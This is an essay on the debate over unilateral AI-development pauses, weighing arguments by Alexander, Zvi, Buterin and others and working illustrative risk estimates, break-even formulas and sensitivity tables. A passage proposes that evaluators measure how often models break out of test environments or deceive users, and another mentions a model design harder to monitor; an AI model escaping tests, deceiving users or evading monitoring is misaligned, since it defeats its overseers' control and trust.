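Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued at length against unilateral restraint in "Against SURA", published by early November 2026. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to the definition Zvi quotes, its supporters believe that companies worried about controlling AI must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. They also believe that worried employees should quit, whether they work on capabilities or safety, and that worried countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries keep racing.

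Alexander divides the alternatives into two plans. Plan A is a global pause. Under Plan C, the fallback if nobody agrees to a pause, the most safety-minded companies build as large a lead as they can, pause just before AI becomes dangerous, use the lead to make their system safe, and release it before the others catch up. Alexander would prefer Plan A but thinks it will probably fail, and that much of humanity's chance of a good outcome therefore depends on Plan C. He objects that SURA damages Plan C to improve the odds of Plan A.

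The two plans correspond to the two branches of the estimate. Suppose a campaign of stopping and quitting raises the probability of a common rule from 10% to 12%, but also raises the risk without a rule from 75% to 77%, because the careful companies have less influence. The overall risk then rises from 68.1% to 68.5%. If the campaign had raised the risk without a rule only to 76%, the overall risk would have fallen to 67.6%. Whether Alexander is right therefore depends on a difference of one percentage point in the risk without a rule, which nobody has measured.

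Zvi agrees that SURA would hurt Plan C if everyone followed it strictly, but he thinks a few more people following it could either help or hurt. He expects moderate versions to help Plan A and perhaps Plan C. The difference between a few more people and everyone matters for an estimate about one developer, because Alexander's strongest examples concern what would happen if all the careful people left.

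### Influence on lawmakers

Fewer politicians may listen to a developer that leaves the frontier. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) is critical of Anthropic's approach, but it calls the policy influence that comes with commercial success one of the best arguments for the company to stay in the race.

However, a developer with influence might not use it to push for a strong rule. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Under the draft, the federal government could halt a training run only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and a single court in Washington accepted it. The government would have to prove that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work, and each order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin isn't sure that a credible 10%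 chance of human extinction within the next year would qualify. The draft would also stop states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports.

Influence can change the strength of a rule as well as its probability. As an invented example, suppose the risk is 75% with no rule. Without the developer's lobbying, there is a 20% chance of a rule that lowers the risk to 6%. With it, there is a 25% chance of a rule that lowers the risk only to 47%. The lobbying makes a rule more likely but raises the expected risk from 61.2% to 68%. If the strong rule had only a 5% chance to begin with, the same lobbying would lower the expected risk from 71.6% to 68%. Whether Anthropic's draft helped or hindered depends on what Congress would have passed without it, and we can't tell that from Wiblin's criticism of its terms.

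A researcher could test the claim about lost influence by comparing how often officials consult a company before and after it holds back, or by looking for provisions that were added to or removed from bills after the company lobbied for the change. It would be harder to find out how much influence a developer would lose by leaving the frontier entirely, since no leading developer has done so.

### The lead that Plan C needs

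Plan C also requires a lead long enough to be useful. In an exchange that Zvi reproduces, Alexander puts the overall probability of doom at 25% and says that a really good version of Plan C would have a more than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replies that he finds it extremely wild to expect a single side to solve the problem with a lead of six to twelve months.

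In Gan's calibration, a developer that spends its whole lead on safety research reduces the hazard afterwards by 64% if the lead is twelve months, 40% if it is six months and 6% if it is three weeks. CA23, who thinks Anthropic is in practice following something close to Plan C, expects it to end up with less than a month to spend on safety research.

A short lead weakens both sides' arguments. As Anthropic points out, a pause by the leader would then delay the frontier very little. But a short lead also leaves little time to make the system safe, so Plan C loses little if the leader gives up its place. An estimate is inconsistent if it treats the lead as too short for a useful pause but long enough to make the system safe.

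Alexander could reply that leads may grow as AI takes over more of the research, or that several careful companies might pause together and share a longer lead. If they did, the relevant lead would be over the fastest company outside the group, which might be Chinese. The average seven-month lag that Epoch AI reports for Chinese models would then be a better guide than the three-week gap between OpenAI and Anthropic.

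Zvi doubts that the companies would use such a lead well. He considers a 90% probability of doom under Plan C reasonable, partly because he thinks the companies are likely to carry out even a workable safety strategy badly. He also worries about what people would do with a superintelligent AI they had managed to control. If he is right, Plan C has less value for SURA to destroy. One could test the point about execution on present models by checking how often companies complete the safety work their own policies require before each release. The worry about later use can't be tested this way.

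### Raising the alarm

Supporters of SURA expect that a company or employee who stops will attract public attention and so make a common rule more likely. The best evidence is the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, who quit in September 2026 and warned in a widely shared post that AI could kill everyone. Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes the pollster David Shor as finding that the importance voters attach to AI rose as much in one week as in the previous year. Nate Soares, who campaigns for a halt to AI development, had arranged to meet one member of Congress, and about six came with questions.

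But an estimate that credited Coxon's resignation with the whole rise in attention would be much too high, because other news contributed too. According to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion of those weeks, the Hugging Face break-in had got the attention of people whom years of talk about extinction had not. New reports then showed that the break-in was worse than people had thought. Public anger about data centres was also growing before Coxon quit.

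The polls also suggest that another alarm would have more effect on how much people care about AI than on what they think of it. Nearly 80% of Americans already favored slowing or stopping AI development, according to a poll Zvi cites, and Shor found that 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Yet even after the jump, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters. Zvi suspects that some of the shift in opinion would disappear after an adjustment for how little most people have thought about the subject.

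A company loses more from a pause than from a resignation, so a pause should be the more convincing signal, for the reason Brandt gave about expensive emissions cuts. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 allow a rough test. If a pollster asked the same question daily or weekly, a researcher could compare the change in answers after each announcement with the change after Coxon's post. But OpenAI announced its pauses along with the accidents that led to them, and the accidents were alarming in themselves.

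If one company paused alone, it could also become harder to win support for a negotiated pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is an invented dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a verified agreement with China and an opponent keeps attacking the idea of pausing alone. If real opponents argue this way, they could cite a company that paused alone and fell behind as evidence that pausing fails. Polls that asked about the two kinds of pause separately, before and after a company stopped, would show whether voters confuse the two.

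These effects all fall under the "raise awareness" half of SURA, which a developer can do without pausing training. A company that published the same evidence but kept training would also cause some alarm, so a pause should get credit only for the additional attention it attracts.

### Whether the safer company should race

Some of the disagreement is moral. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that Plan C amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist plans to win the race, though Alexander presents it more thoughtfully. In Buterin's view, supporters of each plan believe that powerful AI is dangerous, that they are the good people and that they should therefore hurry. He applies a test from Alexander's own earlier essays, which is that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everybody acted that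 way. He argues that Plan C fails this test because if every company considered itself the careful one, they would all speed up.

Alexander, whom Pace quotes at length, answers that he would prefer a mutual pause that includes governments, and that his second choice is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He objects only to the idea that someone who has tried and failed to reach a bargain should then surrender. By analogy, he writes that war is evil but that he would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army.

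Pace offers a different comparison, in which drug cartels in Mexico are arming themselves to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace doubts that the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens. The two comparisons differ in whether the better side's own conduct creates the danger. A Ukrainian soldier who stays at his post doesn't make a Russian victory more likely, but a careful AI company that trains a stronger model may lose control of it.

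That difference is partly empirical, and it is the same relative danger used earlier in the estimate. If the careful company's systems are nearly as likely to cause a catastrophe as its rivals', Pace's comparison fits better. Alexander's fits better if they are much safer and also protect people from the rivals' systems. Evaluators could compare how often each company's models break out of test environments or deceive their users, although today's results might not hold for much stronger systems. Buterin's objection would remain even if the company were safer, because every company can claim to be safer than its rivals.

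### Pauses that end if nobody follows

Alexander mostly argues against stopping permanently. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, says this leaves out the better proposal, in which a leading company announces that it has stopped frontier training, and perhaps smaller capability experiments too. The company would move the affected staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them, and would resume training if the pause didn't lead others to pause.

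Each feature addresses one of the objections to SURA. The company keeps its staff, so it doesn't lose its safety researchers. It continues to sell products, so it keeps revenue and probably some of its political influence. It can also resume, so a failed attempt delays it for only a limited time. The company defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that fits everyone, and it can adjust the definition as others join.

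The effect of a pause depends heavily on how the company divides people between safety and products. In Gan's leader–follower model, a lone pause helps mainly if the leader moves its compute to safety research. A company that used the pause mainly to improve its products would protect its position but reduce the danger very little unless others paused too.

The promise to resume also weakens the pressure on rivals. A rival that knows training will restart in two months if nobody follows can just wait. If the company keeps the length secret, rivals can't plan around it, but they also can't tell whether the company intends to pause long enough to make joining worthwhile. Irving's version would lose the leader less than a permanent exit would, but two months is longer than a three-week lead, so the leader could still lose first place.

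When every company's offer to pause depends on the others pausing, no company has to go first. Alexander might say that a company should simply make such an offer, since it gives up nothing until the others agree. Anthropic made one in June 2026. In January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would join, and he answered "I think so," according to Shapira in *Special Report*.

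Irving also disputes that conditional promises are easier to get. A company that has promised to pause if its rivals do must later decide whether they really have, using ambiguous evidence about their intentions, and he thinks companies seldom act on such evidence. Mixed messages from a company make its intentions even harder to judge. A senior policy employee at Google DeepMind responded to talk of a coordinated slowdown with a mocking cartoon, and Shapira complains that nobody could then tell whether Hassabis spoke for the company.

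Small differences in what rivals require before pausing can determine whether one company's pause spreads. Suppose a company has two rivals, one that would pause if any competitor did and another that would pause only if both its competitors did. If the company pauses, the first rival follows, and then the second does too. But if both rivals require two competitors to pause first, the company pauses alone. Companies know their own conditions better than outsiders do, but they have reasons to misstate them. A company could find out whether its rivals would follow only by actually pausing, and what it learned would be useful even if none did.

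### Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards

Company policies can also spread a lack of restraint. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide how dangerous a model is and what protection it needs. A clause it added in April 2025 lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, takes this as a sign that the companies have built competition into their own rules.

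OpenAI limits this clause with four conditions. It says that it would first confirm that the level of risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's earlier policy contained a similar provision. Anthropic reasoned that it would add little risk by lowering its own safeguards if another developer was already creating a serious danger.

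Both companies' conditions use a but-for test, which is weak when several developers apply it one after another. Suppose one of the three equal developers drops its safeguards, which doubles its hazard and raises the total risk from 75% to 84.2%. The second developer then relaxes its safeguards enough to raise its hazard by a fifth, which adds 1.4 percentage points to the total risk. The third does the same and adds 1.3. Each of these two could call its contribution small, but together they raise the risk from 84.2% to 86.9%.

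These figures are again illustrative, but they show how a developer's restraint can prevent more risk than the developer would have added itself. By keeping its safeguards, the first developer prevents its own 9.2 points of risk and the 2.7 points that the others would have added in response. It prevents those 2.7 points only if the others would have used their clauses. A researcher could look for signs of that after a developer releases a dangerous model with little protection, because OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment.

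A careful developer's exit could have the opposite effect. The exit itself wouldn't activate OpenAI's clause, which depends on someone releasing a poorly protected system. But if it allows a careless company to reach a dangerous capability first, that company's release might activate the clause. An estimate should therefore include the change in the probability of such a release and the effect on other companies' policies.

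OpenAI's founding charter commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, so such a rival's lead would cause OpenAI to hold back. However, the charter leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and companies rarely find it easy to conclude that about a competitor.

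### Amodei's essays and the limits of a domestic rule

Dario Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed moving from voluntary steps to a common rule. Outside evaluators, which Anthropic could accept by itself, come first, then coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and then global cooperation. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, Amodei then published a second part, which presents his five-part vision of what AI legislation should include and the steps Anthropic had already taken alone towards it.

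The essays treat unilateral action as preparation for a legal rule. This seems a more plausible way to change q than a pause that others are meant to copy, because an evaluator inside one company can show lawmakers that the arrangement works before they require it everywhere. To estimate the effect, one would compare what the law eventually requires with what it would have required without the demonstration. The researcher Nathan Lambert, speaking on ChinaTalk's podcast, argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause" as a goal. If he is right, a legal limit on how fast capabilities advance would be hard to enforce.

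Lawmakers could limit inputs instead. The AI Futures Project's August proposals do this, for example by restricting how much compute a company may use for capability research. Inspectors can count compute more easily than they can measure a model's ability. Input limits have to tighten over time, though, because companies keep adding chips and finding ways to do more with each one.

The proposals are for the US government, and a rule that binds OpenAI, Anthropic and Google doesn't bind developers in China. Whether a domestic slowdown is enough depends on how far foreign developers lag behind and how companies use the time. In Gan's leader–follower model, a domestic pause spent on safety research helps greatly, but a monthly ceiling on the leader's hazard increases global risk. So we can't assume that any domestic rule would help as much as a rule common to all developers. R in the formula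 has to include the foreign developers' hazard.

A domestic rule might also affect China's willingness to join. The supporter in Alexander's dialogue argues that a country that is losing the race has more reason than the leader to want a pause. This is plausible for an agreement that stops both, since the trailing country would avoid falling further behind. But when the leader stops by itself, the trailing country can overtake it, a case that Roussel and colleagues' model includes. The same country could therefore refuse to follow the leader's pause and still sign a mutual one, so its refusal would be poor evidence that negotiations are hopeless.

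### Antitrust law and deals between employees

US antitrust law limits how far the companies can go towards a common rule by themselves. The legal risk that Felstead describes comes from agreements, not independent decisions, so it is lower for the kind of pause that Irving describes, in which each company decides for itself whether to follow another's lead. A public offer to pause if particular rivals do is less safe, because US regulators have sometimes treated an invitation to collude as unlawful even when nobody accepted it.

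Antitrust law lowers the baseline probability that the industry will coordinate without the government. But Congress can impose a rule or exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, so one developer's pause can still have an effect by prompting legislation. If the developers would pause together as soon as the law allowed it, campaigning for an exemption might achieve more than any one developer's pause.

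Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* suggests that workers could agree to slow research even when executives can't, because negotiations between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than negotiations between companies. In the post's example, OpenAI's managers want to switch to a model design that is harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic will otherwise build it first. OpenAI's unionised employees refuse, and ask Anthropic's employees whether they would strike if Anthropic tried to build it.

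US labor law protects even two employees who act together over their working conditions, and Alexander argues that many safety issues qualify, including protection for whistleblowers and the automation of the researchers' own jobs. Employees who strike over other safety issues can lose their jobs, but he expects companies to be reluctant to dismiss dozens of researchers who are almost impossible to replace. Resignations hurt a company for the same reason, but employees who stay, unlike those who resign, can threaten to strike again.

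The legal protection is limited to workers who pursue their own interests, and might not apply if executives encouraged the strikes as a way to reach a deal with competitors. The arrangement would also leave out any developer whose staff hadn't organised, including those in China. An agreement between the employees of two of the three developers in the example would bind those two companies at most, and the third could still race.

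## A full estimate, worked from start to finish

One of the three equal developers stops at the start of the 18 months and resumes only if a common rule arrives. Every input is illustrative. The risk without restraint is 75%, and the developer accounts for a third of the hazard. The two rivals do half of the work it would have done, with each unit 1.5 times as dangerous, and otherwise keep their pace. Stopping also creates a 5% chance of a common rule that would not have come otherwise. Under that rule the risk is 5.8%, the unrounded result for Gan's best common rule.

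Stopping removes 0.462 from the total hazard of 1.386. Rivals then do half of the lost work, which would add back 0.231 if they did it as safely as the developer. Because their work is more dangerous, they add back 0.347, which brings the total to 1.271. The table adds these effects one at a time.

| Effect added | Total hazard | Risk | Points averted so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 1.386 | 75.0% | – |
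| One developer stops | 0.924 | 60.3% | 14.7 |
| Half of its work reappears at rivals | 1.155 | 68.5% | 6.5 |
| That work is 1.5 times as dangerous there | 1.271 | 71.9% | 3.1 |
| 5% chance of a common rule | – | 68.6% | 6.4 |

The last line has no single hazard because it is a weighted average of two outcomes, 0.95 × 71.9% + 0.05 × 5.8%. The 5% chance of a rule lowers the result by 3.3 points, slightly more than the exit's direct effect.

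The order of the effects changes the size of each line but not the final 6.4, so the lines do not measure how important each effect is. If the rule came straight after the exit, it would add only 2.7 points, because there would be less risk left for it to remove.

### When the restraint does harm

Suppose the rivals' work is 2.5 times as dangerous instead of 1.5 times. They then add back 0.578, which is more than the developer removed. Without a policy effect, stopping raises the risk by 2.7 percentage points, to 77.7%.

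A common rule could still make the exit worthwhile. Let p be the chance that stopping brings about a rule, P₀ the risk without restraint, P₁ the risk with restraint but no rule, and R the risk under the rule. The exit breaks even when

(1 − p) × P₁ + p × R = P₀,

which gives

p = (P₁ − P₀) / (P₁ − R).

Here that is 2.7 / 71.9, or about 3.8%. At the assumed 5%, the exit averts 0.9 points. A developer that was right about the rivals' danger but overestimated its own political effect by a couple of percentage points would therefore do harm without knowing it.

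The break-even chance depends on how good the rule is. The AI Futures Project guessed that its preferred regulation, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, would leave a risk of about 40%. With that figure, the exit needs a 7.2% chance of producing a rule to break even. If lawmakers had a 30% chance of passing Gan's best rule without the exit, the exit would have to raise that chance by only 2.7 percentage points, because its direct harm would occur only in the 70% of cases where they would not have passed the rule.

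### The same calculation at 25%

In the second version of the example, where the risk without restraint is 25%, the exit alone averts 7.5 points. Displacement reduces this to 3.7, and because the rivals are again 1.5 times as dangerous, it falls further to 1.8. Including a 5% chance of a common rule, under which Gan puts the risk at 3.8%, raises the averted harm to 2.8 points.

This is less than half of the 6.4 points in the first version, but it is a larger share of the risk, 11% versus 8.5%. The policy effect is also smaller, because a rule has less risk to remove. As a result, if the rivals' work is 2.5 times as dangerous, the exit needs a 7.7% chance of producing a rule to break even, about twice the earlier figure. Someone who thinks AI is less dangerous should therefore want stronger evidence of political influence before accepting restraint that does direct harm.

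### Which inputs matter most

A common way to rank uncertain inputs is to give each one a low and a high value, change one at a time and compare how far the result moves. *A Primer on Spreadsheet Analytics* (2008) describes the usual display, a tornado chart, which shows each input as a horizontal bar with the longest at the top. The paper leaves the low and high values to the analyst's judgment. The table applies this method to the first version of the example, starting from 6.4 points. Its ranges, like the central values, are illustrative.

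| Input | Central value | Range | Points averted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement share | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 12.5 to 1.4 | 11.2 |
| Relative danger | 1.5 | 1 to 2.5 | 9.6 to 0.9 | 8.8 |
| Added chance of a common rule | 5% | 0% to 10% | 3.1 to 9.7 | 6.6 |
| Change in the hazard of rivals' own work | none | −10% to +10% | 8.9 to 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Risk without restraint | 75% | 25% to 90% | 2.8 to 6.2 | 3.4 |
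| Developer's share of the hazard | 1/3 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 5.2 to 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Risk under the rule | 5.8% | 5.8% to 47% | 6.4 to 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Chance of a rule in any case | 0% | 0% to 30% | 6.4 to 5.4 | 0.9 |

The overall danger from AI, the subject of most public argument, ranks fifth, below what rivals do with the abandoned work and how safely they do it. But the ranking depends on the range chosen for each input. If the range for relative danger allowed for rivals' work being only half as dangerous as the developer's, the top of that row would be 13.3 points and relative danger would rank first.

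The order changes even more for short pauses. A two-week pause that removes a hazard of 0.012 averts only about 0.07 points after accounting for the same displacement and extra danger. Raising the chance of a common rule by a tenth of a percentage point would avert about as much, so the estimate for such a pause depends almost entirely on a guess about politics.

*Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of these methods in investment appraisal, warns that changing one input at a time misses joint effects, such as those of price and quantity, which are multiplied rather than added. Displacement and relative danger are also multiplied. With a displacement share of 0.8 alone, or a relative danger of 2.5 alone, the exit still averts about one point of harm. With both, it causes 5.3 points of harm.

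The review also points out that tornado charts can't reveal nonlinear relationships. The row for the risk without restraint has this problem. Its ends give 2.8 and 6.2 points, but the central value gives 6.4, which is outside the bar. This happens because averted harm peaks at an intermediate level of danger, as it does with a simple exit.

### What kind of rule to assume

The risk under the rule ranks low partly because the example gives the rule only a 5% chance. But that risk depends heavily on what the rule requires. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan calculates that if such audits made every developer spend 25% of its compute on safety, the developers would race faster and the risk would still be 53.6%. In the example, a 5% chance of making that requirement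 law would reduce the risk by 0.9 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for a rule on pace.

Rules can also break down. The AI Futures Project's plan for an international pause would leave countries with large stocks of idle chips. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research organisation Forethought, argues that if the pause collapsed, the race that followed would be faster and more dangerous than if nobody had paused. Forethought considers this a minor drawback for people who already expect disaster, but a serious one for those who think the default risk is low.

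The example is consistent with that. Suppose a rule has a 30% chance of collapsing, and the race that follows a collapse carries a 90% risk. The average risk under the rule is then about 30% in both versions. If the risk without restraint is 75%, a 5% chance of getting the rule still averts 2.0 points of harm. If it is 25%, the same chance adds 0.3 points, and total averted harm falls from 2.8 to 1.5 points.

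### Harm that depends on the first arrival

The calculation so far assumes that each developer adds its own hazard. If the danger comes from the first system to reach some capability, how much of the abandoned work rivals take up no longer matters by itself. If the leading developer pauses for no longer than its lead and then resumes, it can reduce the risk only by delaying that system, and only if someone uses the delay to make the system safer.

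Let D be the delay in months, which is the shorter of the pause and the lead. Let u be the speed of safety research during the delay, relative to its normal speed. Gan's calibration has a month of normal safety research multiply later hazard by exp(−0.086), so the risk becomes

1 − exp(−H × exp(−0.086uD)),

where H is the hazard without restraint, again 1.386. This leaves out the danger from existing systems during the pause.

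| Delay | Speed of safety research | Risk | Points averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because the developers are level | any | 75.0% | 0 |
| 3 weeks | normal | 72.9% | 2.1 |
| 4 months | none | 75.0% | 0 |
| 4 months | half | 68.9% | 6.1 |
| 4 months | normal | 62.6% | 12.4 |
| 4 months | 2.16 times normal | 48.3% | 26.7 |

In the last row, the leader moves all its capability compute to safety, which under Gan's assumptions slightly more than doubles its rate of learning. The three developers in the main example are level, so the first row applies to them. If one stopped, the entire benefit would be the 3.5 points from a 5% chance of a common rule.

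If the pause outlasts the developer's lead, a rival builds the system first, and the risk again depends on how dangerous the rival's system is relative to the developer's. Suppose this happens after four months of normal safety research, and the rival's system is 1.5 times as dangerous. The risk is then 77.1%, which is higher than without the pause, even though the system arrived later and the rival had all the new safety knowledge. The delay reduces the risk only if the rival's system is less than 1.41 times as dangerous.

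The estimate also holds only if the first developer to complete the transition determines the outcome. If the follower still poses a danger until it too completes the transition, the leader's 12-month pause achieves little in Gan's model, even if the leader spends it on safety research. But if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the same pause lowers the risk from 94% to 47%. In that case, the leader reduces risk far more by publishing what it learns than by keeping it secret.

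### Effects that are easy to count twice

*Revisiting leverage* (2018), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, discusses a similar accounting problem. In its example, a charity spends $5,000 on distributing a magic pill and causes a government to add another $5,000. Together they save 1,000 lives. The government would otherwise have saved 250 lives with its money, so GiveWell credits the charity with 750 lives for its $5,000, or about $6.67 per life. Adding the government's $5,000 to the cost would give $13.33 per life, but it would count that money against the charity twice, because subtracting the 250 lives already accounts for it.

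In AI, this kind of double counting is most likely to involve displacement and pace. If both rivals' own work becomes 10% more hazardous because they speed up, the total hazard rises by 0.092. That is a fifth of what the developer removed, the same as if another fifth of its work had reappeared and was just as dangerous. An analyst who measures displacement from the growth in the rivals' total activity has already included the change in pace and should not add it again. An analyst might also count chips twice, once as displaced work and again as the reason the rivals train faster.

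Gan's figure of 57% for one developer's near-withdrawal already includes the rivals' best response, so adjusting it again for their pace would count that response twice. The 5.8% figure under a common rule likewise includes the safety research that developers complete during the longer transition, so it needs no separate adjustment for that research. If a rival pauses because the first developer did, its pause counts as part of either the rivals' pace or the policy effects, but not both.

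### What to report as a range

GiveWell has to decide whether to make its grants, so it uses a single best guess for how much they divert other funders' money. It also publishes the 25th and 75th percentiles to show how uncertain that guess is. Someone estimating averted harm could give a best guess and the same percentiles for displacement, relative danger and the change in the chance of a rule, and then for the result.

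As a small example, suppose displacement is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, relative danger is equally likely to be 1, 1.5 or 2.5, and the two are independent, which gives nine combinations. Including the 5% chance of a rule, the average is 6.1 points, the 25th and 75th percentiles are 1.4 and 9.6, and one combination does harm. Without that chance, the percentiles are −2.2 and 6.5, and three combinations do harm. Reporting both sets lets readers who doubt the policy effect see what they would have to believe about the rivals.

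### A procedure

1. Describe the restraint, when it starts and ends, and what the developer would have done otherwise.
2. Choose several values for the total hazard and for the developer's part of it. Separate the hazard that adds up across developers from the hazard that depends on the first arrival.
3. For the first kind, subtract the hazard the developer removes. Add the displaced work, multiplied by its relative danger, and any change in the rivals' pace that the displacement figure does not already include.
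4. For the second kind, work out the delay and how much safety research will happen during it. If a rival would arrive first, use that rival's hazard.
5. Add the remaining hazards together and only then convert the total to a probability.
6. Include the change in the chance of a common rule, with the risk under the particular rule that the restraint makes more likely.
7. Repeat the calculation for each plausible combination of inputs and average the results, not the inputs.
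8. Report the central estimate and the 25th and 75th percentiles, with and without the policy effect, together with the probability that the restraint does harm and the break-even chance of a rule.
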